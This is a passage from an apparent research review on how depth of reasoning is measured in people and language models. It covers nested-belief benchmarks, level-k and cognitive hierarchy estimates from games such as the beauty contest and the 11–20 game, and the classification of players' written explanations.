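The most striking comparison for people is at fourth order, where the same participants, reading the same stories, correctly answered 25 of 60 control questions and 4 of 60 certified questions. We would expect this result if they were following only part of the chain and that led to correct answers only on the controls.

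Sixty answers from 20 people is a small sample, and the participants could not reread the story while they answered. They got more than 40% of the first-order questions wrong. Those questions involve no nesting, so the errors suggest that many participants had forgotten or misread the plot. The group also did as well at third order as at first. With only three questions at each order, one unusually easy or hard question can change the score substantially. The control questions always came after the certified ones, so practice may have raised scores on the controls, or fading memory may have lowered them. Wilson's participants, who could reread their stories, did almost as badly on questions designed to defeat shortcuts, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

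Participants rated their confidence in each answer from one to five. Their ratings averaged 4.10 for correct answers and 3.61 for wrong ones, so confidence was somewhat informative. But only 45.4% of their high-confidence answers were correct, and more confident participants were not more accurate.

### What full effective order leaves open

In a certified question, each layer rests on its own event, but You and colleagues state that this does not establish how much reasoning a respondent did. In the second cake story, for example, the answer is the fridge, which is also where Dan himself thinks the cake is. A reader who forgets about Amy, Ben and Carol answers correctly after one step, even though the effective order is four.

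The story can be changed to block this shortcut. Suppose Dan, on his way home, secretly looks through the window and sees the cake go into the oven. He now believes it is in the oven, but none of the others know that, so the answer to the full question is still the fridge. You et al. make a similar distinction among the certified questions, calling a question shortcut-resistant if its answer differs from the answers to all the shorter prefixes, from what the first or last person believes, and from the truth. On certified questions of second order and above, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B answered 64% correctly when a shortcut was available and 10% when it was not. Qwen3-32B, also open-weight, scored 56% and 10%.

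This list is still incomplete. If Dan is at the window, a reader can consider only the last two people, ask where Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, and still answer "the fridge". Wilson and colleagues checked for shortened chains of this kind, but the definition of "shortcut-resistant" does not cover the longer ones.

A reader can also answer the full question more quickly by finding the one event that settles the whole chain, which in the cake story is the last thing all four people watched together. This takes one search, although the wording suggests four steps, and the reader never has to work out what Ben believes or what Ben thinks Carol believes. The method is sound unless people watch one another secretly, because then the order of the names matters. Some of HOPTOM's plots have secret observers for this reason, but full effective order doesn't require them.

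A model can also guess some answers from their position in the story. In HOPTOM's certified questions, the events always run backwards in time from the first person named to the last, so the answer to the deepest question comes from one of the earliest changes. A model that names an early location will sometimes be right. You et al. think this may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. They recommend that future tests vary the timing.

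To find out which parts of a story an answer depended on, they also hid one paragraph at a time from Gemma and Qwen3 and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. For Gemma's correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made the answer millions of times less likely, while hiding a paragraph that settled a shorter prefix reduced its probability by a factor of only about 1.6. A perfect reasoner would show the same pattern, so it doesn't show that Gemma skipped the intermediate layers. In the cake story, for example, the right answer is still the fridge when the pantry paragraph is removed. The experiment confirms that the models used the right evidence but doesn't show how they found it.

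Wrong answers are more informative. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's were the correct answer to a shorter prefix. The researchers took errors of this kind from all orders and hid paragraphs of the stories to test which ones mattered. The paragraph that settled the shorter prefix usually mattered most (in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3), while the one that settled the full question hardly mattered, so the models were answering a shallower question. A judge could use errors in the second cake story in the same way, because each location there belongs to a different layer. "Pantry" suggests that the reasoner stopped at Carol, and "oven" suggests that they stopped at Ben. A single error might still come from misreading the plot, but several at the same layer would be decent evidence of how deeply the person reasoned.

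HOPTOM scores also depend on how the model has to answer. You et al. tested the stories, but not the dialogues, in a second format with seven options, one of them "I don't know". Claude Opus 5.5's score on the certified questions rose from 35.2% to 89.2%. Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points, and GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. Options can give hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers, so the higher score may overstate what Claude can work out. Still, the reading and the nesting were the same in both formats, so the 54-point gap makes it hard to treat either score as a measure of how deeply Claude can reason.

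### Deeper reasoning or fewer slips

Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long reasoning text before it answers, raised the scores considerably. With it, the four models averaged 60.5% on certified fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones. An ordinary instruction to reason step by step had produced 39.3% and 34.8% on the stories. The 20.0% in the table therefore applies to models that answer at once and is far below what they can achieve.

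The gain could mean that thinking lets a model follow more layers, or follow the same layers with fewer mistakes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, using older models and easier questions. They gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini several classic tests, along with simple stories changed in new ways to confuse the models. They tested Claude both with and without thinking.

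Most scores on the classic tests were close to perfect, and thinking made little difference. It helped more on the variations, where Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without thinking answered that Jake would then believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, explaining that Jake had packed the box and written the label. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model had the necessary ability but did not reliably find the right line of reasoning. They connect this to a finding by Yue and colleagues that reasoning training mostly makes a model better at reaching answers it could already reach on some attempts.

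Every model failed one of the variations. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and while he is away Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view, so he will see it. Claude, with thinking on, called the story a classic false-belief task and said Adu would go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they cannot picture the room. Claude also seems to have recognised a familiar type of puzzle and given its usual answer.

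Some of the benchmark results they reuse fit this second explanation. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the questions about false beliefs correctly but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which has no extended thinking, scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A model that usually assumed people's beliefs were out of date would produce scores like o1-preview's, so "robustness" seems to overstate this part of the gain. However, o1-preview also scored 44.4% to GPT-4o's 11.1% on FANToM, where a model must answer a whole group of questions correctly to score.

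The evidence for the robustness reading has other weaknesses. The tests had few questions, and Claude with thinking switched off is not the same as the model before reasoning training. De Haan and colleagues say they cannot estimate the size of the effect. None of their own tests went beyond the fifth level of the Imposing Memory Task, where partial-chain answers often work, so the results can't establish what happens on HOPTOM's certified questions.

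They propose to compare models before and after reasoning training by the share of questions that each gets right at least once in a set number of attempts. If the earlier model catches up given enough attempts, the training has mainly added reliability. But lucky guesses would distort the comparison. In a story with five possible locations, a model that guesses at random will name the right one at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. To use the method on nested beliefs, evaluators would also have to check the reasoning behind each correct answer.

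## Can depth of strategic reasoning be read from a move?

Depth of reasoning should be easier to read from a move in a game than from an answer to a theory-of-mind question. In a well-chosen game, each level of reasoning leads to a different number, so a judge could look up the level that matches the number a player chose. Economists have estimated people's depth of reasoning this way since the 1990s, and researchers now apply the method to language models.

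### How deep people go

In Nagel's beauty contest, typical first guesses fitted one or two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found a similar figure in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a level-k player expects to meet a mixture of all lower levels instead of only level k − 1. They assumed that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of players at level k is τᵏ × e^(−τ) / k!, where τ is the average level. An average of about 1.5 fitted the data from many games. At that average, the model places 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

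Estimates from the beauty contest depend on where players start their reasoning, which the researcher has to assume. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, designed a game with a more obvious starting point. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Anyone who ignores the other player should ask for 20, so 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1, 18 is level 2, and so on down to 11, which is level 9.

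Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, reprint the full results, which came from students.

| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–9 |
| Equilibrium, standard game | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Standard game (108 players) | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 6% | 1% | 13% |
| "Costless" variant (53) | 15% | 40% | 21% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
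| "Cycle" variant (72) | 13% | 47% | 22% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 3% |

Arad and Rubinstein concluded that almost all of their players used at most three levels. But 20% of the players in the standard game asked for 16 or less, which counts as level 4 or higher. They explained the results as a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and people choosing at random. That is plausible, but it means they accepted the level implied by some moves but not others. If the random choosers were spread evenly over the ten numbers, they would make up a third of all players and would include some of the apparent level-2 and level-3 reasoners.

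The median player was at level 3 in the standard game but at level 1 in both variants, which changed the payoffs. In the costless variant, every number below 20 paid 17, so a player lost nothing by going lower still. In the cycle variant, a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus against an opponent who asked for 11. Similar students played each game, so the level a player shows seems to depend partly on the game.

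Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found shallow play, and little sign of learning when people repeated the game. But under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, "perhaps coincidentally". They suggest that hurried players rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers. A judge who went by the moves alone would have concluded that people reasoned more deeply under time pressure.

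### One move, several explanations

In the 2/3 beauty contest, a guess of 14.8 is level 3 for a player who starts from 50 but level 2 for one who starts from 33.3, perhaps because she expects even a careless player to multiply 50 by two thirds once. A player who starts from s and takes k steps guesses s × (2/3)ᵏ, so a judge cannot determine both s and k from the guess alone. One remedy is to let players send messages that reveal their starting beliefs.

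The guess also depends on whom the player expects to face. The guesses below are for players at each level who start from 50, under two different views of their opponents. The second view uses the Poisson mixture with an average of 1.5.

| Level | Everyone else is one level below | Others are a mixture of lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
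| Very high | Close to 0 | About 22.3 |

A guess of 22 is therefore level 2 on the first view, but on the second it could come from someone who reasoned without limit. Levels 3 and 4 are only about a point apart in the second column, so a small arithmetic error would hide the difference.

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) connects the two columns with a theoretical model in which players learn about opponents from something like a leaderboard or a feed, which shows them mostly people who reason almost as deeply as they do. The more selective the view, the closer the guesses come to the first column, even though the player's ability and the payoffs stay the same. If each extra level of distance halves an opponent's visibility, a level-3 player guesses 20.6. The paper also cites work by Alaoui and Penta, who treat depth as something a player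 chooses by weighing the effort of reasoning further against the benefits. On that account, higher stakes or a cleverer opponent can make the same person reason further.

A player with an accurate belief about others' requests can reason one step and make the same request as someone who reasons three. Against the requests Arad and Rubinstein's players made, asking for 17 earned 23 shekels on average, more than any other request. Someone who had watched a few rounds and noticed that 18 was popular would have asked for 17 after a single step. A player using the equilibrium strategy would also have asked for 17 one time in five, because that strategy randomizes over the numbers from 15 to 20, which all earn the same on average against an opponent who also uses it.

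A guess of 0 in the beauty contest is ambiguous for a different reason. A language model can reach it by following the argument to its end, but it may also recall the solution, because the game is a standard textbook example. Testers can make recall less useful by changing the rules. For instance, if players must choose a number from 20 to 100, the same argument ends at 20, and a model that still answers 0 has probably recognised the game but missed the new range.

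### When 19 counts as level 9

Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, rearranged the 11–20 game so that a high number could also be a high level. Players choose one of ten boxes in a row and receive the amount inside. They get 20 more points if their box is immediately to the left of the opponent's. In the standard version the amounts rise from 11 to 20. In the "Extreme" version, from left to right, they are:

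19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20

A level-0 player still takes the 20. A level-1 player takes the box to its left, which now holds only 11. A level-2 player takes 12, and so on until a level-9 player takes 19. According to the level-k model, people should choose the same positions as before, whatever the boxes contain.

The 72 students who played these versions did not do this. In the standard game, 77% of choices were at levels 1 to 3 and only 12.5% were higher, similar to what Arad and Rubinstein had found. In the Extreme game, a substantial fraction of players chose 19, as if they had worked through nine levels. The share choosing 20 also rose, from 10% to 27%.

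Goeree and colleagues attribute this to "common knowledge of noise", meaning that players make errors, expect others to make errors, and choose accordingly. Taking 19 instead of 20 gives up one point but wins 20 if the opponent takes 18, so it raises the expected score if the chance of that is above 5%. The level-1 choice, 11, gives up nine points and raises the expected score only if more than 45% of opponents take 20. Since 27% did, a player who took 11 could expect 11 + 0.27 × 20, or 16.4 points, and would have done better taking 20.

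Their noisy introspection model formalises this. A level-0 player chooses at random. Higher-level players favour options with higher expected payoffs but don't always pick the best one. They choose an option with probability proportional to exp(π/μ), where π is its expected payoff and μ is the amount of noise. Against a random opponent, every box except the rightmost has a 10% chance of winning the bonus, which adds two points to its expected payoff. So 19 is worth 21 points, 18 and 20 are worth 20 each, and 11 is worth 13. With μ = 1, a level-1 player takes 19 about half the time and 18 and 20 about a fifth of the time each. A level-2 player who expects this still does best with 19, which is now worth 22.8.

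On this account, choosing 19 in the Extreme game takes one step of reasoning. In the standard game, choosing 19 takes one step on either account, so that game could not show which account was better. Across the variations that Goeree and colleagues tested, models that included common knowledge of noise predicted behaviour best.

Players also predicted how many of the other 23 people in the session would choose each box. A strict level-k player should predict that everyone will choose the same box, but nobody made such a prediction in the 11–20 games. Most predictions covered three to seven boxes. Players may have expected others to make errors, but they may also have expected others to reason at different levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

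### Designs that separate the levels

A second game can help when a player's starting point is unknown. Suppose a player who guessed 14.8 in the 2/3 contest also plays a version in which the target is half the average. Three steps from 50 give 6.25 in the new game, while two steps from 33.3 give 8.3. The two guesses together identify the starting point and the depth, provided the player keeps both the same across games. Experimenters extend this idea with a set of games in which each depth produces a different pattern of moves. But the depth may not hold constant, since Arad and Rubinstein's variants suggest that a small change in the rules can change it.

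Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoided assuming a starting point by using ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player round the ring. In a simplified version, four players each choose A or B. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to match player 4. Player 4 earns more from one of the options whatever player 1 does.

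The experimenter then makes a second game by changing only player 4's payoffs, so that player 4's better option is B instead of A. Player 3's own payoffs are the same in both games, so player 3 has a reason to switch from A to B only after thinking about what player 4 will do. Player 2 has a reason to switch only after thinking about what player 3 will expect of player 4. Kneeland had each person play both games in each of the four positions, for a total of eight plays.

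| Steps of reasoning | Positions in which the person switches | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No consistent pattern | 7% |
| 1 | 4 | 22% |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | 27% |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 2 | 22% |
| 4 or more | All four | 22% |

The shares are calculated from Kneeland's totals, in which 93% of players were at least rational themselves, 71% also believed that others were, 44% went one step further and 22% went two. The evidence for each step is a change in behaviour, so the method works even if the judge doesn't know what a non-strategic player would choose. The right pattern is also hard to produce by luck. Someone choosing at random would make all eight correct choices in the simplified version once in 256 attempts, but would make any particular request in the 11–20 game once in ten.

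Ring games also have weaknesses. Their layout shows the chain of dependence, so people can start with player 4 and work back one link at a time, which may lead them through steps they would not have thought of themselves. In later experiments, many more people were classified as shallow reasoners when the correct options had low payoff totals and included zeros. Some of Kneeland's players may also have been influenced by how an option's payoffs looked.

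Even a clean result from a ring game doesn't show why a person stops after two steps. They may be unable to go further, or may doubt that the other players would. To separate these explanations, experimenters can replace the other players with computers and tell people exactly how the computers play. Zhang and Sarkar similarly told each model its opponent's level, so a request at the wrong level could no longer be a sensible response to a different belief about the opponent. A wrong move in such a test is better evidence of a failure to reason, although it might still come from misreading the instructions.

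### Language models' moves

Most published estimates for language models come from less careful designs. Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the standard 11–20 game 1,000 times with no extra instructions, and it asked for 19 in 87% of the runs, which at face value makes it a level-1 player. When they told it to think a given number of steps ahead and had it reason through a few scenarios before choosing, its requests varied more, and a weighted mixture of the instructed versions came much closer to the human distribution. The first result therefore shows how the model plays under a bare prompt, but is little evidence of how many steps ahead it can reason.

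Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the 2/3 beauty contest on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At three of the five randomness settings, guesses fell as the models got larger, which Teo interprets as deeper reasoning. However, this trend leaves out two of the six sizes, and the other four would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24.

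The two exceptions are the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. When Teo ran the 3-billion model compressed to four bits per parameter, it guessed about 0.91, which is roughly level 10 counting from 50. With eight bits per parameter, it guessed 44.5, less than one step from 50. The 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every setting. That is less than one step from 50 but exactly two steps from 100 (100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.44). Judging by the guess alone, the largest model could be one of the shallowest in the family, or it could have started from 100 and taken two steps.

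Teo concludes that models are "static" level-k players, which retrieve a level of reasoning that their training associated with a type of game instead of working one out. Much of the evidence comes from a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which pays each of them 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A selfish player contributes nothing, and in a known final round there is no future cooperation to protect. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but when told a round was the last, it still gave its usual amount in all but one setting. Teo sees this as a failure to reason backwards from the end. But a model trained to be cooperative might contribute anyway, so the result is consistent with Teo's account but doesn't establish it.

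Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) collected beliefs as well as moves. Four sizes of Qwen 2.5 played five rounds of a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 200, aiming for half the average guess. When copies of the same model played one another, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models lowered their guesses from round to round, while the two smaller models' guesses stayed within a narrow band. In a second experiment, the four sizes played against one another, and each predicted the average before it guessed.

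| Round | Actual average | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The prediction errors hardly support Natarajkumar and colleagues' claim that the larger models' beliefs tracked the average more accurately. The 3-billion-parameter model's predictions were the closest, off by 14 on average, compared with 19 for the 14-billion model, 22 for the 7-billion model and 31 for the smallest. From the second round on, a player who always predicted the previous round's average would have done about as well as the 14-billion model. The smallest model predicted exactly that in the last two rounds.

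Falling guesses are weak evidence of depth in a repeated game, because a player who takes only one step per round, halving the last average each time, will still approach 0. Stated beliefs are more useful because a judge can compare them with the move. A model that predicts an average of 50 and then guesses 25 has taken one step, regardless of the round. The 1.5-billion model often guessed higher than the average it had just predicted. That can't be a best response in this game, so those guesses don't correspond to any level above 0.

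Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, produced the largest set of estimates, covering 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 trials of each. They used a truncated form of quantal response equilibrium, in which players tend to choose actions with higher payoffs but make errors. Players' levels of reasoning follow a Poisson distribution with average τ, and a level-k player chooses an action worth U with probability proportional to exp(γkU), so a higher γ means fewer errors. Jia and colleagues fit τ and γ to each language model's choices and treat τ as its depth of reasoning. In a game that Stahl and Wilson had used with people in 1994, six language models scored higher than the human players. The estimates for some older language models vary widely in three of the other games.

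| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

The mixed-motive game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Players at every level from 1 up therefore defect, so their choices can't be used to tell level 1 from level 4. The depth estimate still rises with the share of defections, because the fitted model treats nearly all cooperation as random choice by level-0 players. By its formula, GPT-o3-mini's estimate of 3.35 corresponds to defecting about 98% of the time, and GPT-o1's 0.14 to about 57%. A model that cooperated because it valued the other player's payoff would get a low depth score, no matter how deeply it had reasoned.

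Noise also limits what τ can show about depth. If γ is 0, every action is equally likely at every level, so any value of τ fits the choices equally well. Among the 16 models in the main comparison, the published γ is 0.000 in 79 of 208 cases. For GLM-4 it is 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, and in those games the estimated depth ranges from 0.17 to 1.49. Even if rounding hides a tiny positive γ, these estimates provide very little evidence about depth.

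GPT-o1 had the highest estimate in the competitive game, at almost five levels of thinking about an opponent, but its reasoning doesn't look that deep. Jia and colleagues read its reasoning text and found that it consistently compared the options by their worst outcomes, which requires no view about what the opponent believes. In their example, the top row gives 10, 0 or −5, the middle row −10, 5 or 8, and the bottom row 0, 5 or −5, depending on the opponent's choice. The top row ties for the best worst case and has the highest average against a random opponent, so a cautious player or a level-1 player could choose it with no more than one step of reasoning.

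## Can people classify depth from a written explanation?

A guess of 22 in the beauty contest could come from two steps of reasoning, from unlimited reasoning about a mixed crowd, or from a favourite number. A judge might be able to tell which by reading the player's explanation, if the player had a reason to write a good one. In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) designed an experiment in which players can earn more by explaining themselves.

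### The team-message method

The experimenter pairs players at random and anonymously. Each pair plays as one team against the others and splits its winnings equally. A round goes as follows:

1. Each player chooses a suggested move and writes one message to the partner arguing for it.
2. When both have finished, the computer shows each player the partner's suggestion and message.
3. Each player enters a final decision, which may differ from the suggestion.
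4. The computer picks one of the two final decisions at random as the team's move.

The partner's decision counts half the time, and the message is a player's only chance to influence it. A player who thinks 22 is the best number therefore has a financial reason to explain why. Both players write before they hear from each other, so each message contains the writer's own argument.

### Reading each message twice

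Research assistants who know the level-k model then classify the messages in two stages. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* and published the instructions they gave their assistants.

In the first stage, the assistants see only the messages. They record the lowest level of reasoning consistent with each one, and are supposed to choose a level only if it seems impossible that the player reasoned less. They also record the starting belief, which is what the player expects non-strategic people to do. In the second stage, they also see the suggested move and record the highest level that the message and the move could express. If they knew the move from the start, they might read two steps of reasoning into a vague message because the player had suggested 22.

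Two assistants classify each message separately and then meet to settle their disagreements. They leave a field blank if the message contains too little information or if they still can't agree.

Here are three invented messages from the 2/3 beauty contest, with plausible classifications:

| Message | Suggested move | Starting belief | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People will pick about 60. Two thirds of that is 40." | 40 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
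| "Everyone will go low, so let's go lower." | 15 | Blank | 1 | 3 |
| "22 was my shirt number at school." | 22 | Blank | 0 | 0 |

The first writer responds to what others will do but shows no sign of expecting them to do the same. A choice of 40 is hard to classify from the move alone, because it is less than a full step below 50. The message shows that the player started at 60 and took exactly one step.

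The second writer also responds to others, so is at least level 1. The message leaves out how low everyone will go and why. Since 15 is close to the level-3 choice from a starting point of 50, a generous assistant could read "everyone will go low" as shorthand for two steps by the other players and assign level 3. Another might refuse to go above level 2. The third writer's move alone would have suggested level 2.

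### The 2026 replication

Wang and colleagues recruited 72 students at the University of Virginia. Each played three beauty contests and three versions of the 11–20 game, without learning the results in between. One pair of assistants classified the 216 messages from the beauty contests, and another pair classified the 216 from the 11–20 games. The main analysis covers the first game of each type (the 2/3 beauty contest and the Extreme 11–20 game), before the players had practised.

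| Level recorded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, lowest | 13 | 31 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Beauty contest, highest | 15 | 10 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Extreme 11–20, lowest | 34 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Extreme 11–20, highest | 35 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

In the beauty contest, the recorded levels average about 1.1 on the strict reading and 1.6 on the generous one, on either side of the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues estimated from moves. Individual players were harder to place. The assistants gave 56 of the 72 players both a lowest and a highest level, and the two matched for only 28 of them, including 11 at level 0. For one player, the highest level was below the lowest, so the assistants must have changed their reading after seeing the move. The Extreme game left much less room for interpretation, and the levels matched for 48 of 52 players.

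Only 35 players in the beauty contest stated a usable starting belief. These beliefs averaged 57.6, and 13 were exactly 50. A judge who assumed that everyone started from 50 would have been wrong about the other 22 players and could have misjudged their levels. In the original experiment, almost 60% of the higher-level players started from exactly 50.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method reliably recovers the reasoning behind people's choices, partly because the starting beliefs did not differ significantly from the moves of the 11 level-0 players, who suggested 49.8 on average. With only 11 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference. In the replication, new assistants reading messages from new students obtained much the same starting beliefs as in 2014. This doesn't establish that the levels are accurate, because nobody has an independent record of how many steps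 the players took.

The messages were most useful in the Extreme game. As in Goeree and colleagues' experiment, players concentrated on 19 and 20. Under the level-k model, a choice of 19 implies nine steps of reasoning, yet no player's message supported more than two. Of the 72 players, 31 were classified uniquely as level 0. Of the 47 players who suggested 19 or 20, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff.

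Wang and colleagues also offer a level-k explanation. Of the 31 level-0 players, 12 suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the rest were scattered, whereas the standard model assumes that they all take 20. The best reply to these choices is 19, so it becomes a level-1 choice, as it is in Goeree and colleagues' account. No box lies to the left of 19, so the best reply to 19 is to take 20, which becomes the level-2 choice.

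This would work if players knew how level-0 players behave, but their messages suggest they did not. Of the 21 players who stated a starting belief, 13 named only 20, and the best reply to 20 is 11, which earns 31 points. Even against the average of all 21 beliefs, 11 would earn about 25 points and 19 only about 21. A wish for a safe payoff seems to be a simpler explanation for many of the choices of 19.

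### Agreement between assistants

The published classifications in the replication are the ones the assistants settled on after discussion. Their agreement rate before discussion would better show how well people can do this task. In Penczynski (2019), *Using machine learning for communication classification*, the assistants initially agreed on how to classify 60% of 851 German messages about coordination games, in which two players earn money only if they choose the same option.

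In the final classification of those messages, half were level 0 and a third were level 1. Two assistants who assigned levels at random in the same proportions would agree 39% of the time, so 60% agreement is modest, if that figure refers to levels. The assistants agreed more often on the other two sets of messages Penczynski studied, including the set with messages from the 2014 beauty contest, though he gives no figure for that set.

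Assistants agree more often after discussing their classifications, but one may simply be giving way to the other. The analysis excludes messages they still disagree on, which makes classification look more certain than it is.

### Classifying by word counts

Penczynski tested whether a computer could do some of this work. He used a random forest, which combines the classifications of 500 decision trees that sort messages by features such as how often the word "team" appears. The program had no information about word order, and he removed the numbers, so it could not follow an argument or check the arithmetic. He trained it on 90% of the human-classified messages, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until every message had been tested.

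He tried two versions of the program. The table gives the better result for each set of messages and the score for always naming the most common level.

| Messages about | Number | Match with human classification | Always naming the most common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest and hide-and-seek | 176 | 60% | 43% |
| Social learning | 348 | 69% | 66% |
| Coordination games | 851 | 67% | 50% |

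In the social learning game, players guess a hidden fact from a private clue and the guesses of earlier players. Most messages from this game were level 2, so one version of the program did only slightly better than labeling every message level 2, and the other did slightly worse.

The program was weakest on the deepest reasoning. Across the three sets, it correctly classified only one of the 48 messages that people had classified as level 3 or 4. In the coordination games, it recognised only 26 of 122 level-2 messages. It had few examples of deep reasoning to learn from, and they may have used similar words to shallower ones. "Think" was among the most useful words for predicting the level in the beauty contest and hide-and-seek messages, which makes sense because people usually describe nested reasoning with phrases like "they think that we think". But people also use the word without nested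 reasoning, as in "I think 50 is a nice number".

Penczynski's human classifications of the beauty contest messages came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He averaged more than 40 sets of their classifications and got the same results when he used the trained assistants' levels instead. An average of many untrained readers may therefore be a reasonable substitute for two trained ones, at least for training a program like this, though this doesn't show that any individual worker was reliable.

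### Copying out the numbers and computing the level

A current language model can read a whole message, so it could classify levels much as the assistants do. Zhang and Sarkar gave their model judge the simpler job of copying the numbers from another model's reasoning text. An ordinary program then worked out the level from those numbers.

For this to work, each level must lead to a different move, which isn't the case in many games. In one bargaining game, two players divide a fixed pool of items, and the best response to any claim is to claim everything else. A level-1 player claims what the level-0 player left, and a level-2 player claims what the level-1 player left, which is the same bundle the level-0 player claimed. Zhang and Sarkar chose four games in which each level leads to a different move, at least up to level 9.

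| Game | Moves from level 0 upwards | Accuracy when told the opponent's level | Accuracy when shown past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 70, 68, 66, 64, … | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 20, 19, 18, 17, … | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, … | 41–87% | 55–66% |

The ranges cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the first condition, the prompt described the opponent's level in words or named it. In the second, the models could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained random errors. The table gives the results for the move histories with the fewest errors.

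In the first three games, a model can reach a deep move without deep reasoning. Each level subtracts two, so it can calculate the level-8 request as 70 − 16. The ring game is meant to detect this shortcut. Its five players earn a large bonus for being three below one neighbour and a small one for being seven above the other, so the correct sequence jumps up after 11. A model that kept subtracting three would be wrong from level 4 on. When told the opponent's level, every model except Sonnet chose correctly in at least 71% of the ring trials, so those models can't have relied on simple subtraction.

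The model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the rules and the reasoning text but not the opponent's level or the submitted move. It had to support each number with an exact quotation. If a model playing the modified 11–20 game wrote that it expected the opponent to ask for 60, the program identified 60 as the level-5 move and recorded the stated reasoning as level 6. If the model then asked for 58, its move was also level 6.

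With this arrangement, nobody has to decide whether "let's go lower" counts as one step or two, but it depends on writers giving numbers, and more than half of the students in the 2026 replication did not state a usable starting belief. Zhang and Sarkar do not report comparing the judge's extractions with those of human readers. They also left out trials in which the level of either the stated reasoning or the move was unclear, and they warn that this makes the two look more consistent than they are.

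When the models knew the opponent's level, the stated and submitted levels were almost identical at every depth. They also matched when the models saw past moves with few errors, except at the lowest and highest levels. At the highest level in the modified 11–20 game, the models correctly expected the opponent to ask for 52. The level-10 reply is 50, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70. In those trials, a judge would have put the models at level 10 based on their stated belief but at level 0 based on their move.

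Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 default, but the models may instead have noticed the opponent's errors and replied sensibly. Under the formula that generated the histories, this opponent asked for 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 50 wins the 24-point bonus when the opponent asks for 52, so it is worth about 50 + 0.76 × 24, or 68 points, while asking for 70 is worth 70. Against an opponent one level lower, the level-k reply is worth about 72 points, so undercutting is still the better choice, and there the models' moves did match their stated beliefs.

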